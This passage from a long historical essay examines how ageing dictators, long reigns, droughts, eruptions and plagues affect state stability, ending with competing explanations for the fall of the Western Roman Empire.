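Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers whether dictators now live longer, have become better at keeping power, or are older when they first take it. The evidence favours the first two explanations, both of which would lengthen tenures as well as raise ages. The Spectator's *How many countries are led by an octogenarian?* cites Pew Research Center figures for March 2023 that also show older leaders in less free countries. The median age of leaders was 58 in countries rated free, 61 in those rated partly free and 69 in the rest.

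Nyrup links the rising age of dictators to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. But their time horizons have not necessarily shortened, because with better medicine a dictator of 65 may now expect to live about as many more years as one of 55 did in 1950.

### Growth during long reigns

In the best-known study of tenure, Papaioannou and van Zanden examined 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. They found that with each extra year a ruler stayed in office, annual growth in income per head was about 0.13 percentage points lower. They controlled for investment, trade, schooling, population growth and shocks common to all the countries in a given year. On this estimate, growth is 2.6 points lower after twenty years than at the start, a large drop in a sample where it averaged only 1.6 per cent. The accumulated loss would leave income per head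 more than a fifth lower than if growth had held steady. Inflation also rose and democratic institutions weakened the longer a ruler stayed.

Slow growth is unlikely to have caused the long tenures, because leaders tend to lose power when the economy does badly. If anything, this tendency would make long reigns look less harmful than they are. Papaioannou and van Zanden also plot four countries, including Mobutu's Zaire and Mugabe's Zimbabwe, where incomes mostly held up early in the reign and fell later. These cases are less persuasive, because a ruler whose economy collapsed in his third year might not have lasted long enough to be included.

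The effect was strongest in single-party states. It was undetectable in oil producers, where a ruler can live off oil revenue however the rest of the economy performs. It also disappeared in countries with a long history of statehood, such as Egypt and Ethiopia. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that older states have stronger institutions to restrain a ruler. The figures for young republics may therefore be a poor guide to empires with established bureaucracies.

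It is harder to tell why growth slowed. The 2012 paper attributes the slowdown to poor information and a shrinking time horizon. The published version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), keeps the information problem but replaces the shrinking horizon with the "winner effect", a change in personality that comes with success. The data give some reason to doubt that horizons shrank. About 89 per cent of rulers survived each year in office, however long they had already served, so a ruler in his twentieth year could expect about nine more, the same as a new one. This is only an average, and an ailing ruler of 80 would have a shorter horizon.

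*No Country for Old Men* tests the effect of a ruler's time horizon more directly, using data on dictators in 116 countries. In its model, a dictator spreads the economy's resources over the reign he expects, and growth falls when death or overthrow becomes more likely. The data support this prediction even after controlling for tenure. But the study compares each dictator with himself at other ages and also controls for the calendar year. Age, tenure and the calendar year all increase together, so the result has to depend on something that doesn't rise in a straight line, such as the chance of dying.

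If old autocrats did as much damage as these studies imply, growth should recover when they die, but Jones and Olken found no clear recovery. The harm may outlast the ruler, or it may be smaller than the African figures suggest.

### Are old rulers more warlike?

The evidence on war is mixed. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, studied more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. In personalist regimes, where one individual dominates the government, the relative risk instead fell as the leader aged.

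*Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) found the opposite among elected leaders. It compared countries where the older of two candidates of very different ages barely won with countries where he barely lost. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Countries that chose the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict. For democracies, this is stronger evidence than the larger study, in which older leaders may have differed from younger ones in many other ways, including their time in power. Neither study supports the idea that an autocrat becomes more aggressive simply because he is old.

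### Aurangzeb and the Qianlong emperor

Aurangzeb ruled the Mughal Empire in India from 1658 until he died in 1707, aged 88. In 1681 he moved south to the Deccan plateau to conquer its remaining sultanates and crush the Marathas, a rising Hindu power. He never returned to the north. By 1689 he had annexed the sultanates and executed the Maratha king. He spent his last 18 years besieging hill forts, which the Marathas often retook.

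Aurangzeb's long tenure explains this better than failing energy does, because the war was his own and he would not give it up. He was still campaigning in his eighties. Within months of his death, one of his sons released the Maratha heir, whom the Mughals had held since 1689. By 1719 the Mughal court had conceded the Marathas a share of the Deccan's revenue.

Aurangzeb's long life also left him with elderly heirs. Three sons fought over the throne, and the winner, Bahadur Shah, was already 63 and died less than five years later. The throne changed hands five more times by 1719. But the Mughals had no settled rule of succession, and Aurangzeb had himself won the throne by fighting his brothers. A younger emperor would also have had too little land revenue to assign to a growing nobility, though the shortage might have been less severe if he had stopped the war earlier.

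The Qianlong emperor of China came to the throne in 1735 and abdicated in 1796 so as not to reign longer than his grandfather, but he kept real power until he died in 1799, aged 87. From the mid-1770s he favoured a young guards officer named Heshen, who came to control access to him and sold influence on an enormous scale. Ageing alone doesn't explain this. Lord Macartney, a British envoy who met the emperor in 1793, thought he looked no older than sixty. The length of his reign may also have mattered, since he had been on the throne for forty years when Heshen rose.

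The White Lotus Rebellion broke out in 1796, and commanders stole much of the money meant for suppressing it. The new emperor, Jiaqing, could do little while his father lived. Within days of his father's death he had Heshen arrested, and he soon forced him to kill himself. He replaced failing commanders, and the rebellion was over by 1804. This is about as close as we can get to the counterfactual test, and the old emperor's hold on power had evidently made the war worse.

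Jiaqing could not remove the pressures behind it as easily. By the 1790s China had more than 300 million people, roughly twice as many as a century earlier, but the number of county magistrates had barely grown. The far deadlier Taiping Rebellion began when the emperor was 19. Qianlong's age and long tenure help explain why his government handled a crisis so badly, but not why worse crises followed over the next half-century.

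### Would dictators last much longer if they did not age?

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used databases of political leaders to try to estimate how much longer rulers would stay in power if age did not affect their risk of losing it. He described the work in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of losing power at each point in a reign, and then removed the effect of age. Authoritarian leaders lasted about 12 years on average, and he estimated that without the effect of age they would have lasted only about four years more.

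At a constant hazard, these averages imply a yearly risk of losing power of:

- with ageing: 1/12, or 8.3 per cent a year
- without ageing: 1/16, or 6.25 per cent a year

The difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so ageing accounts for a quarter of the risk. Sandberg said the figure is modest because few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by the dangerous people around them. He also said that the risk starts high, falls as a dictator eliminates his rivals, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing. The share due to ageing should therefore be well below a quarter for a young dictator and above it for an old one.

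Sandberg does not seem to have published the model. He called it a little statistical model that he had been "playing around with". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, elsewhere mentioned a paper, but the interview's reading list doesn't include one. Without the data and equations, nobody else can check the four-year figure.

The estimate also assumes that other people would behave as they do now. Agelessness might provoke more coups by worsening the crown prince problem, since the heir would never inherit unless someone killed or deposed the ruler. It might also prevent some coups, because supporters would no longer desert a ruler they expected to die soon.

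The economist Bryan Caplan thinks ageing matters far more for the most firmly entrenched rulers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave an ageless Stalin an 80 per cent chance of still being in power. Stalin had made even mild criticism deadly and had nuclear weapons to deter invaders. Policy changed radically within weeks of his death. Of the totalitarian regimes he discussed, Caplan could think of only one that had fallen while its leader was alive, Pol Pot's Cambodia.

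Nazi Germany, another of his examples, hardly counts as evidence of durability, because Hitler killed himself as Soviet troops closed in. That leaves Stalin and Mao, who held supreme power for a combined total of roughly fifty years. Caplan's 80 per cent, over the 65 years from Stalin's death to the interview, implies an annual risk of overthrow of about 0.34 per cent. If the true risk were 2 per cent, there would still have been a 36 per cent chance of both men avoiding overthrow for those fifty years, so two long reigns can't settle which figure is right. At 2 per cent a year, an ageless Stalin would have had only a 27 per cent chance of lasting until 2018, and at the 6.25 per cent implied by Sandberg's average, less than 2 per cent.

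But an average says little about a dictator as entrenched as Stalin. In a comment on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024), Yoav Ravid points out that dictators differ from democratic leaders less in their average time in power than in how widely it varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two dictators in every hundred have such a firm grip that they would rule for a thousand years on average if they did not age:

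| | Average time in power if dictators age | Average time in power if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 98 ordinary dictators | 12 years | 16 years |
| 2 firmly entrenched dictators | 30 years | 1,000 years |
| All 100 | 12.4 years | 35.7 years |

When dictators age, the two entrenched dictators raise the average by less than half a year, so a statistical model could easily miss them. Without ageing, those two would account for more than half of all the years that dictators spent in power. Records of mortal rulers can't rule this out, because death has always ended the longest reigns before anyone could see how long they might have lasted.

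## Can plague, drought and eruptions bring down an empire?

Droughts, epidemics and volcanic eruptions strike states regardless of who rules them. The Antonine Plague reached the Roman Empire in about 165, under Marcus Aurelius, one of its most admired emperors. Historians disagree about whether such shocks can destroy a stable empire or only finish off one already failing.

### From a bad harvest to a rebellion

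A large eruption throws sulphur high into the atmosphere, where it forms droplets that scatter sunlight. This cools summers and can weaken the monsoon, so crops may suffer cold and drought together. In the study of Chinese dynasties discussed earlier, Gao and colleagues describe how the government can then collect less tax and grain just when it has to feed the hungry, and how people may leave their land or rebel. A big eruption could also threaten a Chinese dynasty's right to rule, because it could bring both disasters and strange skies, which the doctrine of the mandate of heaven treated as signs that heaven had abandoned the dynasty.

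Stored grain can delay a famine. Suppose a kingdom's granaries hold half a year's food and a drought cuts each harvest to 60 per cent of what people normally eat. In the first year the stores cover the gap, with a tenth of a year's food left over. In the second year people go short by 30 per cent. By the third the stores are empty, so people go short by 40 per cent, and many have already eaten the grain they needed for planting.

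A plague kills taxpayers and soldiers but leaves the fields intact. Suppose an empire has 10 million taxpayers who each pay one coin, and it spends 6 million coins on its frontier army. If plague kills three taxpayers in ten, revenue falls to 7 million. The frontier is just as long, so the empire still needs an army of the same size, which costs 8 million if scarce recruits demand a third more pay. But the survivors have more land each, and wages rise, so a plague can cause fiscal strain while relieving the population pressure that Goldstone thought brought states down. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* describes both effects in the Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman Empire, after plague arrived in 541.

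### The danger of matching dates

Much of the evidence for these shocks comes from natural archives. Ice in Greenland and Antarctica preserves sulphur from eruptions in yearly layers. Trees in dry country grow narrow rings when rain fails. DNA from old teeth can show which microbe infected someone, but not how many people it killed. Papyri record rents, taxes and land sales in detail, but they survive mainly in Egypt.

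Historians can easily find false matches between these archives and political events. Suppose severe droughts come every 50 years, and historians can date both droughts and collapses only to within 20 years. A drought and a collapse could be 40 years apart and still seem to coincide. Every collapse would then have a matching drought, even if drought had never harmed a state.

### Eruptions and Chinese dynasties

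China is a good place to look for a real connection between eruptions and collapse because its chronicles are precise and many dynasties fell. Gao and colleagues compared 68 dynastic collapses with 156 eruptions recorded in ice cores between the years 1 and 1915. For 62 of the collapses, at least one eruption occurred between ten years before the collapse and two years after it. The two extra years allow for errors in the dates.

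That is less striking than it sounds, because eruptions came every 12 years on average. If they were scattered at random, about 65 per cent of 13-year windows would contain at least one, so about 44 of the 68 collapses would have had one by chance. To test whether the real association was stronger than that, Gao and colleagues used a computer to give the collapses random dates 10,000 times and count the eruptions nearby. Only about five in 10,000 random trials would have as many eruptions nearby as the real dates did (*p* = 0.0005). Eruptions more than ten years before a collapse showed no significant association with it.

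The true odds are probably less extreme. The ten-year limit gave the strongest result of all the limits tested, although shorter ones also passed the usual 5 per cent test. Collapses also come in clusters. The Min dynasty fell in 945 and the Later Jin in 946, so the same eruptions count towards both. If the computer placed each collapse at random, independently of the others, such shared matches would look rarer than they are.

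Some of the largest eruptions of the past two thousand years, including Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 and Tambora in 1815, brought down no Chinese dynasty. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at how much warfare preceded each of the 25 collapses after 850. Warfare and volcanic force were negatively correlated, at −0.41, so dynasties that fell amid little war tended to have suffered larger eruptions. In years without a collapse, the correlation was close to zero. Both results would be expected if war and eruptions were independent and either could bring down a dynasty. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 after more warfare than any of the others and without an eruption. The Ming had both, with eruptions in 1637 and 1641 during years of heavy fighting. Still, a correlation of −0.41 across 25 cases leaves most of the variation unexplained.

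Warfare usually died down within a few years of a collapse. Gao and colleagues suggest that the mandate of heaven also helped to end the fighting, because a new dynasty could present its victory as proof of divine approval. The eruptions may have helped to end ruling families, but Chinese government continued under new ones.

### The Hittite drought

The Hittite state disappeared more completely. The Hittites ruled much of Anatolia, in modern Turkey, from their capital at Hattusa, and fought Egypt for supremacy in the Near East. Their last known king came to the throne around 1207 BC. By 1188 or 1177, depending on the Egyptian chronology used, an inscription of Ramesses III listed them among the victims of seaborne raiders. Archaeologists now think the court emptied Hattusa and left before anyone burnt it.

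Manning, Kocik and colleagues studied juniper timbers from Gordion, 230 kilometres west of the Hittite capital, in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (2023). They treated the narrowest 6.25 per cent of rings as signs of severe drought, because a modern weather station nearby records too little rain for cereals in about that share of years. Between 1270 and 1135 BC, consecutive years of severe drought occurred only once, from 1198 to 1196, give or take three years. Carbon isotopes in four of the trees also point to unusual dryness at about that time.

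The match in dates is suggestive but could be luck. The Hittite state ended within a span of 20 or 30 years, and a single drought at a random date between 1270 and 1135 BC would have had between a one in seven and a one in five chance of falling in that span. The geography is stronger evidence for a link. People in the Hittite heartland lived on grain, the state taxed it, and carts could not bring in enough from the coast to feed a landlocked capital. Several texts from the 13th century BC mention famine or grain shortages in Hittite lands. Farmers in the region planned for one bad year, and three in a row would have exhausted most stores.

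There are two reasons to doubt that drought alone caused the collapse. A tree weakened in one dry year may grow slowly in the next even if the rain returns, so three narrow rings do not necessarily mean three equally dry years. The Gordion trees also show a similar run of narrow rings from 1494 to 1492 BC, a period the Hittite kingdom survived. Manning and colleagues themselves conclude that the later drought "contributed to, but did not solely cause" the collapse.

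Research from Stockholm University helps explain why such droughts are so hard to anticipate. The worst dry periods in the eastern Mediterranean came when several natural climate cycles coincided (Delaryd, 2026, *Klimathändelser förstärkte krisen under sen bronsålder*). Down To Earth's *Drought caused Late Bronze Age civilisations like Mycenaeans, Minoans and the Hittite* presents the same research as explaining what toppled these societies, a stronger claim than the tree-ring evidence supports. Researchers have also moved away from drought as the sole explanation for the decline of the Maya cities of Central America. Sória (2026), in *Seca não explica sozinha colapso dos Maias, aponta estudo*, describes a study of 294 sites that examined political instability and migration as well as climate.

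### Rome's three plagues

The historian Kyle Harper argued in *The Fate of Rome* (2017) that climate and disease were central to Roman history. In his account, the empire prospered during centuries of warm, wet and stable weather, and three pandemics struck as the climate worsened. The Antonine Plague ended a long period of growth. The Plague of Cyprian, from about 251, came amid invasions and civil wars that nearly broke up the empire. Bubonic plague arrived in 541, while the emperor Justinian was trying to reconquer the west, and left the Byzantine Empire too weak to keep its richest provinces in the next century.

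Harper later helped to produce a climate record from seabed mud off southern Italy. The mud contains the remains of algae, some of which prefer warm water and others cold. *Climate change, society, and pandemic disease in Roman Italy* (Zonneveld, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record shows cold periods from about 160 to 180, from 245 to 275 and after 530, each overlapping one of the three pandemics. The paper suggests that cold could have promoted disease by causing hunger and migration or by changing the numbers of animals that carry it.

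But the dates of the mud may be off by up to 12 years, so the first cold period could have begun in 172, seven years after the Antonine Plague began, and the second in 257, six years after the Plague of Cyprian began. Two other cold spells, around 130–145 and 200–215, had no pandemic. The match with Justinian's plague is much firmer, because tree rings and written reports of a dimmed sun independently date the start of severe cold to 536.

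Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018) answered Harper in a three-part review, *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*. They agreed that historians should take the environment into account but thought he had attributed the empire's fall almost entirely to it. They said he overlooked a major controversy over the Antonine Plague and supported his account of Justinian's Plague with "rhetorical flourishes but little evidence". The Antonine controversy is hard to settle partly because nobody has identified the microbe. Smallpox is the leading candidate, but *Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome* notes that measles is also possible.

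Timing is another problem for Harper's argument. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, three centuries after the Antonine Plague and 65 years before Justinian's. The first two plagues may have left lasting weaknesses, but neither can have triggered the fall of the west, and Justinian's came too late to have contributed.

### How deadly was Justinian's plague?

The third plague could still have crippled the Byzantine Empire. The highest estimates, according to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, are that it killed between a quarter and a half of the empire's people within a few years. Such figures often rest on a few vivid eyewitness accounts. One lower estimate, of 20 per cent for the first wave, applies the death rate in Constantinople, the capital, to the whole empire, though the crowded port probably suffered more than most villages.

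In *The Justinianic Plague* (2019), Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues looked for signs of mass death in eight kinds of evidence, including laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen and graves. If a third of the population had died, the pollen record should show scrub replacing crops, and burial customs should have broken down. But according to Archaeology Magazine's summary of their findings, farmland near eastern trade routes stayed in use, coins kept circulating and mass graves did not become more common. Mordechai and colleagues concluded that some cities had terrible outbreaks but many others did not, and that plague played no significant part in transforming the Mediterranean world.

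The historian Peter Sarris replied in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021) that the plague's importance should not be measured by how few texts mention it. He pointed out that the historian Procopius had broken off a huge military narrative to describe it. The University of Cambridge summarises his other evidence. In March 542 Justinian issued an emergency law that supported the banks and referred to the "encircling presence of death". In 544 he tried to cap wages because workers were taking advantage of a labour shortage. His government also issued lighter gold coins, the first such reduction since the currency began in the fourth century.

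The wage law is the best of this evidence, because labour probably wouldn't have become scarce so suddenly unless many workers had died. But the law came from Constantinople, where everyone agrees that the plague was severe, and may reflect conditions there more than in the provinces. The lighter coins could be due as much to Justinian's expensive wars with Persia and in Italy as to the plague.

A mass grave at Jerash, in Jordan, has since strengthened the case for severe local outbreaks. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) describes plague DNA recovered from five people buried there, the first such find in the eastern Mediterranean. The bacteria were almost identical, which suggests a single outbreak. The grave held about 230 bodies in the chambers of a disused racecourse, and Archaeology Magazine's *Remains of Byzantine Plague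 Victims Studied* (2026) reports that they were buried within several days. The grave dates to sometime between about 550 and 660, so it may belong to a later wave than the one Justinian's laws describe.

A single grave can't show how many people died across an empire. Hendrik Poinar, a geneticist who worked with Mordechai, had already warned in Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn't that bad, say researchers* (2019) that "the presence of the pathogen does not in itself mean catastrophe". The total death toll remains unknown, but even if the highest estimates are right, the plague did not destroy the state. Justinian's armies had conquered most of Italy by 554, and the Byzantine Empire lasted until 1453. Sarris accepts that the empire was resilient, but argues that surviving a disaster doesn't mean the disaster was minor.

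### The Black Death

The same bacterium caused the Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347. Historians commonly estimate that it killed between a third and a half of the population within about six years, and Nature Asia (2025) gives a death rate of up to 60 per cent in some regions. If mass death were enough to destroy states, many should have fallen.

Most states survived the Black Death. England and France lost a large share of their people and soon went back to fighting each other. The English government tried to hold down wages, as Justinian had, and faced a great revolt in 1381, but the monarchy survived. Venice remained a republic and kept Crete and its bases in Greece, though it lost Dalmatia to Hungary in 1358. The Mamluk sultanate of Egypt and Syria suffered badly but lasted another 170 years. The Golden Horde, a Mongol state north of the Black Sea, fell into two decades of civil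 war from 1359, but the war began as a struggle for the throne after its khan was murdered.

A plague could make states more likely to fall even if most survived it. Suppose it doubles each state's risk of falling from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year for 20 years. Out of 20 states, about four would fall in that time instead of two, and a historian could easily miss the difference. The Black Death shows that a state can survive losing a third of its population, but it doesn't rule out that such a loss makes collapse more likely.

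Mortality also varied widely by region. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* used pollen to show that some regions lost much of their farming while others lost little. Pollen can therefore reveal severe depopulation, which makes the smaller changes in the sixth-century pollen record more informative.

Good institutions could even help spread plague. Science News' *A volcanic eruption might have helped bring the Black Plague to Europe* describes research by Martin Bauch and Ulf Büntgen, who found signs of a large tropical eruption around 1345. Cold, wet seasons followed, and harvests failed across southern Europe. Italian cities had the ships and money to import grain from the Black Sea. These imports saved many people from famine but probably brought in the plague.

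### The same shock in different states

Each eruption is an accident, but at a rate of one every 12 years, a dynasty that lasted a century would span about eight, so some natural shock is as certain as the death of a king.

A state can do little about the rate of such shocks in the hazard equation, but it can do a lot about the chance that one will be fatal. A dynasty can feed its people from its granaries through a bad harvest, unless its armies have already emptied them. That would help explain why the Chinese dynasties that fell after smaller eruptions had usually been fighting more beforehand.

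Institutions also affect whether an empire survives these shocks. Justinian's officials responded to plague with targeted laws on banking and wages, and the state kept working. The Ottoman Empire survived the drought and revolts of the 1590s. Sarris writes that the plague "exacerbated and tested existing structural weaknesses", so the same disease could do far more damage in a weaker state.

How well a state withstands a disaster depends as much on its enemies as on its reserves, because power is relative. The Black Death killed people in both France and England, so neither kingdom gained a decisive advantage. Drought usually strikes less evenly. Manning and colleagues think the dry years that ruined Anatolian harvests may have spared other parts of the Near East, which would have left the Hittites starving while their neighbours could still feed their armies.

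## Why did the Western Roman Empire fall?

The western half of the Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, long after the first two of Rome's great plagues and decades before the third. In 395 it still stretched from Hadrian's Wall to the Sahara. By 476 it held little outside Italy, and that year the commander of the Italian army forced the last emperor to retire. The historian Peter Heather notes in *Visigoths and the fall of Rome* that this was exactly a century after two groups of Goths, fleeing steppe nomads called the Huns, reached the Danube and asked for asylum.

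| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 376 | The eastern emperor Valens lets a large group of Goths cross the Danube, and they soon revolt |
| 378 | The Goths destroy Valens's army at Adrianople and kill him |
| 394–395 | The emperor Theodosius defeats a western usurper, then dies; his young sons Arcadius and Honorius inherit the East and the West |
| 405–409 | Vandals, Alans and Sueves cross the Rhine, plunder Gaul and enter Spain; a usurper from Britain takes over Gaul |
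| 408–410 | Honorius's government executes his chief general, Stilicho; Goths under Alaric invade Italy and sack Rome |
| 418 | The Goths settle in Aquitaine, in south-west Gaul |
| 429–439 | The Vandals cross to North Africa and capture Carthage |
| 451–452 | Attila's Huns invade Gaul, then Italy |
| 454–455 | The emperor Valentinian III kills his chief general, Aetius; Aetius's men kill Valentinian, and the Vandals sack Rome |
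| 468 | An eastern and western expedition fails to retake Africa |
| 476 | The general Odoacer deposes Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor in Italy |

### Two hundred and ten causes

In 1984 the historian Alexander Demandt published a list of 210 proposed causes of Rome's fall. Kempe reports that he drew them from more than 500 opinions going back to antiquity. The English version in the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire* includes bankruptcy, blood poisoning, and bread and circuses. Another entry is hyperthermia, from too many hot baths. In a passage that Laudator Temporis Acti (2020) reproduces, the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins suggests that hyperthermia might have led to impotence, which is also on the list.

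Such a list explains little because it doesn't weigh the causes or connect them. Some entries, such as anarchy, describe the collapse itself. Others, such as "barbarization" and "anti-Germanism", contradict each other. Many were equally true of the East, which survived, or of the West in centuries when it flourished. A useful explanation has to show why the West fell when it did and the East didn't. Thinking Out Aloud (2009) points out that anyone who starts the story at Adrianople must explain why the loss of an eastern army brought down the West decades later.

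### Decay from within

Edward Gibbon, who published *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* between 1776 and 1788, thought the empire had grown too large to sustain itself. He also blamed Christianity, complaining in a passage quoted by the Kirk Center that the clergy had preached "patience and pusillanimity" and that the last of the military spirit lay buried in the cloister. But the Eastern Empire, which survived the fall of the West, was at least as Christian and also had many monks.

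A. H. M. Jones, who compared the troubles of the empire's eastern and western halves, gave a more practical account of internal decay. He argued in *The Later Roman Empire* (1964) that the state supported too many "idle mouths", including officials, clergy and a much larger army than before. Heavy taxes drove farmers off the poorer land, which left fewer taxpayers. This is close to Tainter's later theory that societies become prone to collapse when added complexity brings them less and less benefit.

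Archaeologists have since undermined the economic part of Jones's argument. From the 1970s, survey teams went field by field collecting broken Roman pottery that modern ploughs had brought up. Dense scatters mark settlements, and the pottery styles date them. In an essay for History & Policy, Heather reports that the number of settlements peaked in the fourth century almost everywhere apart from small areas of northern Britain and north-eastern Gaul. He grants that a large rural population may be a poor one, and that pottery gives no evidence about taxes. Still, total output must have been high. Many of the new officials were also local landowners who had once sat on town councils, so the state had added fewer unproductive people than Jones supposed.

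A narrower version of Jones's argument still holds. In an extract from a 2005 book, reproduced in Residua's *The Buoyant but Plateaued Economy* (2009), Heather writes that many provinces were producing as much as they could, and that the state had already raised taxes sharply a century earlier to pay for armies against Persia. The West in 400 was prosperous but had little to spare in an emergency.

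### Neighbours that Rome made stronger

Heather's own explanation is a case of diffusion. He argues that a Germanic group in the first century could field a few thousand warriors at most. By the fourth century, larger coalitions such as the Franks, Alamans and Goths faced Rome along its whole European frontier, and contact with Rome had done much to create them.

The garrisons on the Rhine and Danube bought food and leather from farmers across the rivers. Roman traders wanted amber and slaves, and emperors paid yearly subsidies to friendly kings. Raids brought in more wealth. Most of this wealth reached the groups nearest the frontier, so groups further away armed themselves to take a share, and the leaders who could gather the most warriors prevailed. Roman attacks gave small groups another reason to combine. The new Germanic words for authority in this period all came from words for a war-leader.

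Conflict with Rome also strengthened Persia. The Sasanian dynasty won much of its prestige by defeating Roman emperors in the third century, and Rome needed about fifty years to find the men and money to contain it. This used up the reserves that earlier emperors could have drawn on to fight invaders in the west.

The Huns then drove two waves of migrants into the empire, in 376–380 and 405–408. Heather thinks the Romans could have dealt with each group if it had come separately. By 440 the survivors had merged into two alliances, the Visigoths in southern Gaul and the Vandals in Africa, each made up of three immigrant groups of 10,000 or more warriors. He treats the Huns' arrival as an accident, but if they had come in the first or second century, they would have displaced groups too small to survive a first encounter with the Roman army. In his account, the growth of Rome's neighbours made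 the shock dangerous, and the Huns' arrival determined when it came. The New York Sun's *How Could an Empire Fall So Fast?* quotes his conclusion that there is "not the slightest evidence" the West would have ended in the fifth century without the barbarians.

Guy Halsall (2017), in *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe*, thinks the barbarian threat to Rome has been greatly exaggerated. Rome had at least 400,000 well-equipped soldiers, and he doubts that any confederacy beyond the frontier could have threatened its existence. He argues that the Goths of 376 surrendered in 382 and ceased to be a single group, and that Alaric's followers came largely from Goths the Romans had recruited to replace the army lost at Adrianople. Halsall had earlier summed up his position by saying that the end of the empire caused the barbarian invasions. *Two worlds become one* (2012) revises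 this, arguing that when the frontier collapsed, the established means of migrating across it disappeared too.

The 400,000 men were spread over the whole empire, and many belonged to local garrisons, so an emperor could send only a fraction of them against an army in Gaul.

Genetic evidence favours Halsall's picture of ordinary migration. *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* finds that people from the north moved towards the frontier as individuals and small kin groups. The researcher Joachim Burger told the reporter Will Dunham that most of them came generations before the empire ended, which he thinks contradicts the story of a "mass barbarian invasion". But this evidence comes mainly from farming communities in Germany. The Vandals took Africa with an army, and an army of 15,000 could seize a province of millions without leaving much trace in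 its people's DNA.

### An empire at war with itself

Other historians, including Omissi in *Civil war and the end of the Roman Empire* (2022), consider civil war the main cause. Rival emperors fought one another in 48 of the 142 years from 284 to 425, and 54 men claimed the highest imperial title, according to *Made tyrants by the victory of others* in Ancient Jew Review. Adrian Goldsworthy argued in *How Rome Fell* (2009) that the constant threat of usurpers made emperors put their own survival ahead of good government. They divided commands so that no subordinate became too strong, which also made it harder to fight foreign enemies. *Mapping the Fall*, by Omissi and Lindholmer, traces the West's fragmentation back to 271.

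Börm (2018), in *Westrom*, goes further and denies that anyone conquered the West. He argues that kingdoms replaced the emperor's government only after repeated civil wars had ruined it, and he compares the kingdoms' rulers to the generals who fought over Alexander the Great's empire. Jeroen Wijnendaele, who reviewed the book's first edition for sehepunkte (2016), finds the comparison useful but imperfect, because Alexander's generals had made their careers beside him, while many western warlords started out on the edge of Roman power.

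Halsall explains why the civil wars became so damaging after 395. Fourth-century emperors had lived near the frontier, in cities such as Trier, where they could watch their armies and give offices to the nobles of Gaul. This arrangement needed an able adult emperor. Honorius was ten when he inherited the West, and Valentinian III was six. Courtiers and generals fought for control of each boy, and the court withdrew to Italy. Villas in northern Gaul were abandoned, Britain rebelled, and payments to allied kings beyond the Rhine became unreliable. Halsall argues that the Rhine frontier was almost unguarded when the Vandals crossed it, because its troops had probably left to fight other Romans.

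As central government weakened, provincial nobles made their own arrangements with the nearest army. Senators in Aquitaine worked with the Visigoths, and those in the Rhône valley with the Burgundians. Walter Goffart argued in *Barbarians and Romans* (1980) that the government settled such troops mainly by assigning them tax revenue, so that a landowner paid a Gothic soldier what he had previously paid the state. That would explain why landowners protested so little. Goffart called the fall of the West "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* and Peter Heather's *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (both 2005) oppose the view that the West accommodated its newcomers and was transformed. Heather thinks landowners came to terms because they couldn't take their estates elsewhere. Even if a settlement suited them,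 it did lasting harm to the state, because taxes that went to the Goths no longer paid for soldiers under the emperor's control.

Neither civil war nor invasion looks sufficient alone. The empire had fought civil wars throughout the third and fourth centuries and stayed together, partly because the winner took over the loser's provinces and taxpayers. After 406, foreign armies inside the frontier could keep whatever they seized while the Romans fought each other. But the West often won when one general was firmly in charge. By 416, the general Constantius had suppressed the usurpers and brought the Goths under control. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Empires and Barbarians”* reproduces a passage in which even Ward-Perkins, who stresses the invasions, accepts that Roman leaders often gave civil wars priority over them.

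### Lost provinces and lost taxes

Civil war and invasion both reduced the West's tax revenue. The empire depended on a professional army, and the army depended on taxpayers, as Ward-Perkins stresses in a passage that Chicago Boyz quotes. Provinces paid less tax after being plundered and none while occupied, so the government could afford fewer soldiers and lost more provinces.

A small loss can grow quickly in this way. Suppose a state needs 100 units of revenue a year to defend itself, an invasion cuts its revenue to 90, and for every 10 per cent its army falls short, it loses 5 per cent of its remaining revenue over the next decade. After ten years it has 85.5 units, after thirty about 71 and after fifty about 49. Most of the damage comes late, so a modest recovery in the first decade would help far more than the same recovery in the fifth. The example assumes that a smaller state is no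 cheaper to defend. This was roughly true of the West, where Italy itself needed more troops once the Vandals had a fleet at Carthage.

The West's full accounts are lost, but some figures survive. In 413, after the Goths had ravaged Italy, the government cut taxes by four-fifths for five years in most of the centre and south. Using an official army list, Heather estimates that some 76 of the about 160 regiments in the western field army in 395 had disappeared by around 420. The army had more regiments on paper by then, but 62 of the new ones were frontier garrisons reclassified as field regiments. The list doesn't show who destroyed the missing regiments, so Heather can attribute the losses to barbarians and Halsall to other Romans.

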